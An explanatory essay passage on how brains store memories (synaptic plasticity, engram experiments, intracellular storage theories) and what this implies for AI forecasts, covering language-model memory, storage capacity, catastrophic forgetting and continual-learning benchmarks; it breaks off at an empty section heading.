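Neuroscientists know a lot about how experience changes the connections between neurons, and they can make a mouse act on a memory by shining light on the right cells. They know much less about how those cells represent what the mouse learned. Some sceptics distrust all forecasts about whether faster hardware will produce general intelligence because they think scientists understand too little about how brains form memories.

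Richard Semon, an early advocate of a physical theory of memory, named the lasting trace of a memory the engram. *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation* describes how Karl Lashley later searched for engrams by damaging different parts of the cortex in rats that had learned to run mazes. The rats got worse at the mazes no matter which part he damaged, so Lashley concluded that the brain spreads each memory widely.

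### How a connection between neurons grows stronger

When a neuron fires, it releases a chemical at its synapses that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. In its simplest form, the rule is

Δw = η × x × y,

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If either neuron is silent, nothing changes.

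Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, review the evidence that real synapses do something similar. The best-studied process goes like this:

1. The sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron. Each receptor contains a channel that is normally blocked.
2. If other signals have already excited the receiving neuron, the change in voltage unblocks the channel. It therefore opens only when both neurons are active at about the same time.
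3. Calcium flows through the channel and sets off a chain of chemical reactions.
4. The synapse becomes more sensitive to glutamate, partly because the receiving neuron adds receptors. The dendritic spine, the tiny bump that receives the signal, often grows as well.

Neuroscientists call this lasting increase in synaptic strength long-term potentiation, or LTP. Calcium can also weaken a synapse, depending on how much enters, where and when. In the classic experiments, a synapse grew stronger if the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order was reversed. These changes affect only the synapses that took part, so a neuron with thousands of synapses can adjust a few without changing the rest.

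Most of the evidence that long-term potentiation (LTP) underlies memory comes from blocking it. Drugs and genetic changes that prevent LTP usually prevent learning too, though they may also disturb other things. More precise experiments have since made the case stronger. One group trained animals to fear the artificial activation of a hearing pathway, erased the fear by weakening the pathway's synapses, and restored it by strengthening them again. Another group erased a newly learned movement by weakening the spines that had grown during practice. But Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone could create a memory in an untrained animal just by setting its synapses to the right strengths.

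### From hours to years

Early long-term potentiation (LTP) uses proteins that are already in place and lasts a few hours at most. LTP that lasts for days needs new proteins, which a neuron can make near the synapse from existing messenger RNA. LTP that lasts for weeks or longer also needs the cell's nucleus to switch on genes and send out new messenger RNA. In one experiment, LTP lasted at least a year.

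The nucleus serves the whole neuron, so the new proteins have to reach the right synapses. The leading explanation is that an active synapse sets a chemical tag, not yet fully identified, that captures useful proteins as they pass. A weakly stimulated synapse can even capture proteins that the cell made in response to strong stimulation elsewhere, when the two stimulations are hours apart. This might be why people remember trivial details from around the time of an emotional event.

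Consolidation turns a fragile new memory into a stable one. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or shortly after training, but don't affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. Long-term memories also survive operations in which surgeons cool a patient so deeply that brain activity almost stops. An established memory therefore can't depend on neurons continuing to fire, so it must depend on some more stable physical change.

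A slower kind of consolidation reorganises memories over weeks, months or years. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. According to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award winner Sangyoon Ko*, textbooks have long described memories gradually moving from the hippocampus to other regions. Ko's research showed that memories also change within the hippocampus. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that new neurons rewire the hippocampus so that a precise memory gradually becomes a general one. When researchers stopped new neurons from growing, mice kept the precise version.

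It is harder to explain how a memory lasts longer than the material that holds it. Most proteins at a synapse have a half-life of two to five days. The fraction left after t days is

2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life. Even with a half-life of five days, only 1.6% of the original molecules remain after a month. Spines come and go as well. In one part of the mouse hippocampus they last one to two weeks on average, while estimates for the cortex range from 4% turnover a month to 40% in eight days, partly because researchers used different methods to look at them.

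A pattern can survive the replacement of its parts, just as a choir can keep its sound while its members change. Abraham and colleagues also describe a more flexible possibility, in which synapses keep changing but the network still gives the right response. Suppose a neuron adds up two equally active inputs. Synapse strengths of 3 and 5 give a total of 8, and so do strengths of 4 and 4. A large network has far more combinations that work equally well, so many of its synapses could change without the memory being lost.

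### Switching a memory on with light

In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT made mice recall a fear by activating neurons that had been active when they learned it. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, explain the approach, and *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* gives the genetic details:

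1. Neurons switch on a gene called c-fos when they have been very active. The researchers used mice in which this also leads the neuron to make channelrhodopsin, a protein that causes it to fire under blue light. An antibiotic in the mice's food, doxycycline, keeps this system off.
2. The researchers took away the antibiotic and gave each mouse a mild shock in a particular box. Neurons that were active during the experience began making channelrhodopsin.
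3. They put the antibiotic back, so that later experiences would not tag more neurons.
4. They placed the mouse in a different, harmless box and shone blue light into its hippocampus. The mouse froze, as frightened mice do.

Other experiments used the same idea in different ways:

| What researchers did to the tagged neurons | How the mice behaved |
|---|---|
| Activated them in a harmless box | Froze as if they remembered the shock |
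| Silenced them during recall | Froze less than usual |
| Activated neurons tagged in one box while giving a shock in another | Later feared the first box, where nothing bad had happened |
| Activated neurons tagged in infancy, after the mice had grown up and forgotten | Recovered the memory |

These experiments show that particular neurons matter for a particular memory. Activating them can trigger recall, and silencing them impairs it. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* extends this finding to several brain regions. Lashley was therefore right that a single memory can be widely spread, though it still depends on specific cells.

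But triggering a memory by activating those cells doesn't show how they encode it. The light makes all the tagged neurons fire at a fixed rhythm, and the rest of the brain processes their signals as it normally would. The researchers know what the memory is about only because they know how the mouse was trained. They couldn't work it out from the tagged neurons alone.

Freezing is also a crude measure of recall. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* objects that the light might cause fear without any recollection, or just startle the mouse. Startle is unlikely, because the same light did not cause freezing in mice that had never received a shock. Fear without recollection is much harder to rule out, though the false-memory experiment is some evidence against it, since the mice feared one particular box.

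Researchers have since tried to find where in the tagged cells the memory is stored. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues, also in Tonegawa's laboratory, gave mice a drug that blocks protein production right after training. The mice forgot, and LTP disappeared at the synapses the researchers checked, but shining light on the tagged neurons still brought the memory back. The group proposed that the pattern of connections stores a memory, while the strength of the synapses determines how easily the animal can retrieve it. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* disputes this, because mice can also recover the memory if given the drug again just before the test. This suggests the first dose left the memory intact but made it harder to retrieve.

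Work in South Korea offers some support for the laboratory's proposal. The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* reports that learning increased the number and size of synapses between tagged cells. A single dose of the drug reduced the growth in size, but part of the increase in number remained. Natural recall then weakened, while artificial recall could still work.

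Hebb's rule suggests that neurons that are active together should connect mainly to each other. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with three-dimensional electron microscopy in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* and found no such preference. Instead, neurons that had been active during learning formed more connections overall, through unusual terminals called multi-synaptic boutons that each contact several receiving spines. This result may be compatible with Hebb's rule, because a neuron that forms more connections with all its neighbours also forms more with other neurons that were active during learning, but in that case "neurons that fire together wire together" is a poor description of the wiring.

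### Gallistel's case for storage inside cells

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks neuroscientists have been looking for memory in the wrong place. He and the computer scientist Adam King argue that a brain, like a computer, must be able to store a number and read the same number back later. An animal that remembers how far it walked, for example, needs that distance to find its way home.

Trettenbrein (2015), in *Commentary: Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure*, summarises Gallistel and King's argument that synapses can't be the basic unit of memory. The strength of an association depends on several things, such as how often two events occurred together and how intense they were. If a synapse multiplied these two numbers, a strength of 12 could mean three pairings at intensity 4 or six at intensity 2, and nothing in the synapse would show which. Gallistel and King therefore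 expect the basic unit of memory to be a molecule, or part of one, inside the neuron.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, with two signals a fixed time apart. The cells learned the interval, and the results indicated that the timing came from inside the cell rather than from the surrounding network.

DNA is one candidate for the molecule that stores memories. Cells can attach a small chemical group to particular sites on their DNA, a process called methylation, which usually turns nearby genes down. Each site can be on or off, like a bit in a computer, and the marks can survive when the cell repairs its DNA. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested something similar in 1984.

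Gallistel's argument against synapses applies less strongly to groups of synapses than to single ones. If a second synapse in the example recorded only the number of pairings, we could infer from its strength of 3 that the intensity was 4. Artificial neural networks also store many facts in connection strengths that mean nothing individually. This shows that connection strengths can hold retrievable information, though it doesn't prove that brains work the same way.

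Storing memories inside the cell also poses a problem, because learning changes only some of a neuron's thousands of synapses and a mark in the nucleus would have to record which ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest that neurons might exchange this information by passing RNA to each other, but call the idea speculative.

### Experiments on Aplysia

The most direct evidence against synaptic storage comes from *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. It has only about 20,000 neurons (Carney 2018, *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*), and biologists have worked out what many of them do. When something touches its siphon, a tube for expelling water, the slug pulls the siphon in. After a series of electric shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for much longer. This effect, called sensitisation, can last for days.

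In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014) grew sensory and motor neurons together in dishes. They applied five pulses of serotonin, the chemical that the tail shocks release in the animal, and the number of contacts from sensory to motor neurons nearly doubled. The next day they gave some cultures a reminder pulse followed by a drug that blocks protein production, which returned the number of contacts almost to its original level. The neurons had lost 68% of the new contacts but also 56% of the original ones, and had grown others.

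The team then gave whole animals a similar treatment, which seemed to erase their sensitisation, but training too brief to affect untrained animals brought it back. Some trace of the memory must have survived, and Chen and colleagues suspected that it was in the nucleus. However, they counted contacts in dishes and measured memory in animals, so they did not show that the same animals had lost the relevant synapses. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* offers a synaptic interpretation, in which the treatment erases only a special subset of synapses that held the memory. That would explain why, in three laboratories' experiments, the treatment returned connections to their original strength without removing all the synapses.

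The same laboratory then tested the role of DNA methylation. In *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance*, Pearce, Cai and colleagues (2017) found that a drug that prevents methylation eliminated even consolidated memories. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) extracted RNA from the nervous systems of trained animals and injected it into untrained ones. A day later, those animals kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 38 seconds when touched, compared with about 5 seconds for animals that received RNA from untrained donors. A drug that prevents methylation blocked the effect.

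This is hard to explain if memories are stored only in synapses. But each group in the main comparison had just seven animals, and similar claims about memory transfer in the 1960s were discredited when other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results. Sensitisation is also an extremely simple memory. The team found that the RNA made isolated sensory neurons more excitable, and that effect could lengthen a reflex without the RNA carrying any details of an experience. To show that RNA carries such details, researchers would have to transfer a more specific memory, such as the route through a maze.

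Newer evidence also casts some doubt on the idea that changes in gene activity maintain the memory. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* reports a 2026 experiment in which trained *Aplysia* still showed some sensitisation after most of these changes had faded. Methylation could outlast the changes in gene activity, so the result doesn't refute Gallistel, but it makes the simplest version of storage in the nucleus less plausible.

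### Whether astrocytes hold part of the trace

Astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that supply neurons and help regulate synapses, may also take part in memory. In 2024 Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine tagged astrocytes that had switched on the gene c-fos while mice learned to fear a place. The mice froze when the researchers put them somewhere else and reactivated those astrocytes.

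The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that more researchers are arguing that astrocytes contribute to recall, but that a lack of tools has held back attempts to prove it. The experiments on astrocytes have the same limitation as those on neurons. An astrocyte could trigger a memory by exciting neurons that store it, without storing anything itself. Even so, a complete map of a brain's neurons and synapses might leave out something that its memories need.

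### Memories that survived hibernation

Hibernating animals lose many synapses but still remember things such as the location of food. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* describes an experiment that used this fact to find out which synapses a memory needs. Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues, based mainly at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, published it in August 2026.

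Mice do not naturally hibernate, but researchers put them into a hibernation-like state by activating certain neurons. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* describes how some mice first learned that a particular place meant a mild shock, while others learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze. The mice then spent two days in artificial hibernation. Synapses in the hippocampus began to disappear within 30 minutes, and more than half were gone within 24 hours. GEN's *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* adds that neurons fired about 70% less than usual.

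After waking from hibernation, the mice remembered as well as mice that had not hibernated. Recordings showed that neurons in the hippocampus represented places the same way as before. If every synapse in the engram had been essential, the mice should have forgotten a great deal.

Large spines were no more likely to survive than small ones, although neuroscientists had long expected strong synapses with large spines to preserve memories. The two arrangements more likely to survive were multi-synaptic boutons, which Uytiepo and colleagues had already linked to learning, and clusters of spines close together on one neuron that all belonged to the same engram. As the mice recovered, many lost spines grew back where they had been.

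For comparison, the researchers put other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that stops synapses from growing stronger. These mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and they forgot what they had learned. This fits the idea that clusters preserve memories, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that losing the clusters caused the forgetting. To show that, researchers would have to disrupt only the clusters, which the team hopes to do.

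The University of Tsukuba's announcement, WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), presents the role of this architecture as established. The paper describes the architecture as "associated with" memory retention, and Lin told GEN that the team had not proved a causal link. Tanaka also doesn't think the results, which concern how memories last, count against LTP as the way memories form.

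Something must have guided the regrown spines back to their old positions. The surviving clusters may have done so, or the sending neurons' fibres may have stayed in place and met the new spines at the same points. A record inside each cell could also explain it. The experiment weakens the view that each strong synapse is a permanent store, but doesn't settle whether the surviving connections hold the full record.

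### What neuroscientists believe

Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues wrote in *What is memory?* (2016) that there was "a clear consensus" that engrams are in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this in late 2024 by surveying 312 neuroscientists, and a clear majority (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strength.

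The agreement was also fairly shallow. Respondents reached no consensus on how fine a brain scan would have to be to read out a memory, when given options ranging from whole cells down to the quantum states of molecules. More than half thought the scan would have to record the types and positions of at least some individual biological molecules, which is far more detail than a wiring diagram contains.

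They were just as divided on whether a motionless brain holds enough information to recover a memory. About 46% thought it possible in principle to read at least one specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure, and 32% disagreed. For a brain preserved with an existing chemical method, the median estimate of the chance that this could be done was 41%, but estimates clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median.

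Only 12.1% of the engram specialists invited to take the survey responded, as did 7.3% of a broader group who had presented work at a neuroscience conference. The 70.5% figure would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points if the respondents were a random sample, but people interested in reading memories from preserved brains may have been more likely to reply, and the margin doesn't account for that. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving brains.

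Survey respondents also estimated when scientists would achieve whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings and therefore its behaviour. The median estimates were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

### What limits whole brain emulation

A brain emulation has to do more than behave like the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the actual memory or report that it had none.

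Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows that processing power is not the main obstacle to brain emulation. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. An ordinary laptop could easily run a simple model of that size. Yet by 2025 researchers had reproduced only some of the worm's behaviours, and the survey's median forecast was that a full emulation would come almost sixty years after the diagram. Some of the delay reflects a lack of effort, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, but much of it comes from missing data.

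A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly or with what effect. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The images show little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how a synapse behaves. Nobody can yet reliably work out a neuron's function from its structure alone.

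Recording the neurons in a living brain would help fill this gap, but no method has captured every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The effective amount of data in neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law. Recordings alone also can't determine synaptic strengths, because different sets of strengths can produce the same activity, as in the example of 3 and 5 or 4 and 4. Researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see how the rest respond, ideally in the same animal whose wiring they later map. Datasets that combine these responses with a wiring map are extremely rare.

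The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first *C. elegans* diagram to about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes. Better AI and cheaper computation would clearly help with this part of the work.

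Hardware limits simulations of mammals' brains, mostly through memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips. Storing one four-byte number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the low estimate for a human brain, would take 400 terabytes. That would fill about 2,000 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and the chips would have to exchange signals constantly. Researchers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but they used highly simplified neurons and lacked the data to make the simulations resemble any actual brain.

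Nobody knows how much of the simplification matters. An emulation might need to model astrocytes, hormones, chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons at once, or the rules by which synapses change. If Gallistel is right, it would also need to model the molecules inside each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect nearly all these data from the same individual and find out which details a model needs to behave like the animal.

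## What ignorance about memory implies for forecasts

Since neuroscientists can't yet read a memory out of a brain, some people conclude that nobody will build a general intelligence soon. Their reasoning has two steps:

1. Nobody knows how brains form memories.
2. So general intelligence is far off.

The first step is exaggerated, given how much neuroscientists know about synapses. But even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow without a premise that connects brains to machines. There are at least three candidates:

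- A machine has to copy the brain to be generally intelligent.
- Engineers have to understand memory before they can create it.
- Ignorance about memory makes estimates of the required hardware less certain.

The forecast depends on why ignorance about memory matters. If machines have to copy the brain, general intelligence has to wait for neuroscience, perhaps for a century. If engineers need a theory of memory, it has to wait for a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If ignorance only makes the hardware estimates less certain, general intelligence could come later or sooner than forecasters expect.

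### An essay from 2022

In an online essay published in October 2022, a former AI researcher put the chance of general intelligence by 2050 at less than 1%, mainly because of working memory, defined as the ability to recall past observations in the near future. The researcher claimed that AI had no working memory at all and that science could not explain how human working memory works.

The first claim relied on a strict test. The author counted something as working memory only if a network could carry it beyond a single step of backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for gradient descent. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM failed because each training step covers only a limited stretch of text. Transformers failed because they mix information from every position at once, and the author thought they could not tell that one item came before another.

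The essay's other complaints were that few AI methods last and that nobody has a usable mathematical definition of general intelligence. It called the chance of solving these problems slim, and the forecast came from taking "slim" to mean 1%.

One reader compared the forecast to an old newspaper article that said aeroplanes were at least a million years away. The author replied that AI lacked something critical, but didn't mind that artificial networks lack the electrical spikes of real neurons. The author therefore did not think machines had to copy the brain in every respect. But when another reader asked whether AI researchers needed to know more about human memory, the author said they certainly did. The forecast seems to rest on the assumption that engineers have to understand memory before they can create it.

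### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

Whole brain emulation is the only route to general intelligence that requires copying a brain, so neuroscientists' median estimate of about 2125 for a human emulation applies only to that route. Programs already translate and prove theorems without imitating real neurons in any detail.

The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also uses the comparison with flight, which engineers achieved without having to work out how to flap wings. The comparison shows that copying nature is sometimes unnecessary, but memory is such a case only if machines can remember things in some other way.

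### Where AI models keep information

Language models use three kinds of memory:

| Where | How information gets in | How long it lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, also called weights | Training | Until further training changes it | Number of weights |
| Context, the text the model is processing | The model reads or writes it | Until the text leaves the context | Memory on the chips |
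| External stores, such as files and databases | The model or other software saves it | Until someone deletes it | Finding the right item later |

A model uses its context through attention, the weighted sum that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). The weight that token t gives to token s is

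w_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d),

where q_t is the query of token t, k_s is the key of token s, d is the length of these lists of numbers, and the sum runs over all the tokens that t can look at.

Suppose a contract names the tenant on page 1, and the model must write the name again on page 200. If the name scores 5 and each of 100 other tokens scores 0, the name gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 100), or about 60%. The model can retrieve the name directly, however far back it appeared. Language models also receive information about each token's position and can use only earlier tokens, so the essay was wrong that they have no sense of order.

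Hardware contributes directly to this kind of memory, because the model has to store keys and values for everything it has read. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and in each layer the key and the value for a token are 1,024 two-byte numbers each. Every token then takes 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than a chip with 200 gigabytes of memory can hold. Cheaper memory chips make longer contexts affordable without any new idea about memory.

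External stores work more like a notebook. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, other software has usually saved some facts and put them back into the context. Agents on long tasks also write notes, and when the context fills up, they replace most of it with a summary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares these systems to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones, so they rely on diaries.

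AI already had working memory in the ordinary sense when the essay claimed it had none. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, notes that GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model can learn from text in its context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could later hold about two million tokens in context, or roughly 25 novels. The essay's stricter test is hard to apply to a finished model, which does no backpropagation while people use it. But an agent that reads its own note after the original text has left its context is, by any reasonable standard, recalling a past observation.

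GPT-5 has some working memory, but it earned only four of the ten points for working memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

### How much a weight can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can hold in its weights. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model that completes a sum correctly may have memorised the answer or worked it out. They therefore trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

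The amount memorised is the information in the data minus the information still needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help:

memorised bits = H(data) − Σ log₂(1/p),

where H(data) is the total information in the strings and p is the probability the trained model gives to each correct token. For example, a token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities carries 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, only 3 bits are still missing, so the model has memorised 8.

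As the researchers added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision held no additional information. The largest model in these tests had about 7 million weights, and larger models might differ.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, and puts the likely range at 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a different family of small transformers trained to memorise random labels. Capacity evidently depends on the model and the task, but in all these studies it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Faster chips with more memory therefore let developers build models that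 store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

A model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights holds about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they are full and then rely more on general patterns, which take up less room. Limited storage may help to produce general skills, because if a model could memorise everything, finding patterns would help it less.

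### Whether engineers have to understand memory first

Developers had been building models with these memories for years before Morris and colleagues measured how much the models could store. The models came to store facts as a by-product of reducing prediction errors, and nobody decided which weights should hold the capital of France.

This contradicts the premise that engineers must understand memory before they can create it. The essay's criticism of the science of human working memory may have been fair, but developers improved the working memory of AI models without waiting for that science. Memory also evolved in animals without anyone understanding it.

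A weaker version of the premise is still plausible. The transformer's designers did not know what it would learn, but they knew how to give it access to earlier text and how to train it. Somebody may still have to find a design and a training method for a kind of memory that existing models lack. Continual learning is a good candidate for sceptics to cite.

### Why new learning erases old

A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, gets corrected and is much better after six months. In a June 2025 blog post, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of such learning in language models a "huge huge problem". thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model starts with, and that rewriting its instructions is a poor substitute for experience. This is the strongest remaining argument from memory, because people learn this way every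 day and models do it badly.

Developers could in principle let a model keep training on its work. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. It happens because many skills share the same weights, as a tiny network with two weights can illustrate:

1. The network's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.
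2. It now has to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1.
3. The network now gives 4 instead of 2 on the old problem.

The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both problems, so the network had enough room for both. Training on both together would have found that solution, but training on the new problem alone did nothing to preserve the old answer. A larger network has more ways to fit old and new knowledge together, but it can still overwrite the old if nothing in the new training protects it. According to Transformer, there is even some evidence that larger language models forget more.

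Brains seem to reduce this problem by dividing learning between the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, and the cortex, which changes more slowly. AI researchers have borrowed the idea of learning at several speeds, so neuroscience may help them even though they don't have to copy the brain.

The gap is also partly deliberate. If every conversation changed a chatbot's weights, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Companies therefore have reasons to freeze the weights even if they find a good way to update them.

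### Ways to reduce forgetting

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) divides the standard methods into rehearsal, regularisation and changes to the architecture. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, which would have solved the problem in the two-weight network. This method needs the old data, and processing that data again takes extra computation.

Regularisation discourages changes to weights that matter for old skills. In one common form, training minimises

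new error + λ × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²,

where w_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i is an estimate of how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. If λ is too high, the model keeps its old skills but can hardly learn anything new.

Architectural methods leave the old weights alone and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small correction to a large table of weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 table has 16.8 million weights, while a typical correction is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have about 65,000. LoRA works well for modest changes, but *Transformer* compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which will not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

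Recent work suggests that some forgetting has a simple cause. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training to find where the damage occurred. Most of it was in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. An output embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to score a token as a candidate for the next one. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so training only lowers the score of a token that never appears.

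A one-line change to the training software removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight setups, with models of up to 12 billion weights. It did not make the models worse at learning the new material. The eighth setup was unstable. Combining the change with rehearsal removed 80% of the forgetting in one case. This is a large gain from a small, ordinary engineering change, but it only prevents damage from retraining, and the model still has to get useful lessons from its own work.

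*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes more ambitious designs from researchers at Google. Titans, from the end of 2024, has a memory module that changes its own weights while the model is in use, mostly in response to surprising input. Hope, from November 2025, has layers that update at different speeds. In one experiment, a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary attention, learning the second language made it forget the first, while a version with memory that updated at three speeds retained almost all of the first language.

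These models were small by current standards. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Hope's lead author also doubted that the design would be enough.

Learning in the weights would also require more memory if each user had their own version of the model. A chip can now read one set of weights from memory and use it to answer many people at the same time. If a hundred users each had their own weights, the chip would have to read a hundred times as much data. Each user's copy of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take up 140 gigabytes. Cheaper memory would therefore help companies offer continual learning to many people once someone has a method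 that works.

### Tests of learning in use

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names. Good notes on the early questions should help it answer the later ones faster. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so the agent also has to discard what is no longer true.

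They compared each system with a version of itself that started afresh on every problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%. The best system in the June 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context, gained 25.4%. When the same model had to keep a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. Systems often held on to early conclusions even after feedback showed those conclusions were wrong.

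Spending more did not reliably help. The most expensive system cost $62.80 per run and gained 8.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% for $7.60. But Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that remember through text, and none that change their weights, so we can infer little from the results about methods like Titans.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models did not improve over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it. Players lose cards to fatigue each round. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round, the models about 2.1 and an expert 0.6, and practice did not bring the models closer to the expert. The models also tried few of the possible decks. Epoch AI concluded that using more computation while a model is running does not overcome every weakness.

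That result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a learning score as a model's best result in the last two of ten games minus its best result when it gets only two games. In July these scores were zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

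The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 volunteers completed the study, and for them Epoch AI compared the last two games with the first two, which may exaggerate how much they learned. A fairer measure might put the models even closer to human learning. But the models learned only through notes and summaries, over ten games. A person keeps a skill for years without rereading instructions, and some skills are hard to write down.

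As with the freelance projects, this progress was too fast for cheaper chips to explain much of it. Newer models took better notes and used them better, even though their weights were frozen. This suggests that some of what sceptics call continual learning does not require changing the weights.

### Whether more computation would be enough

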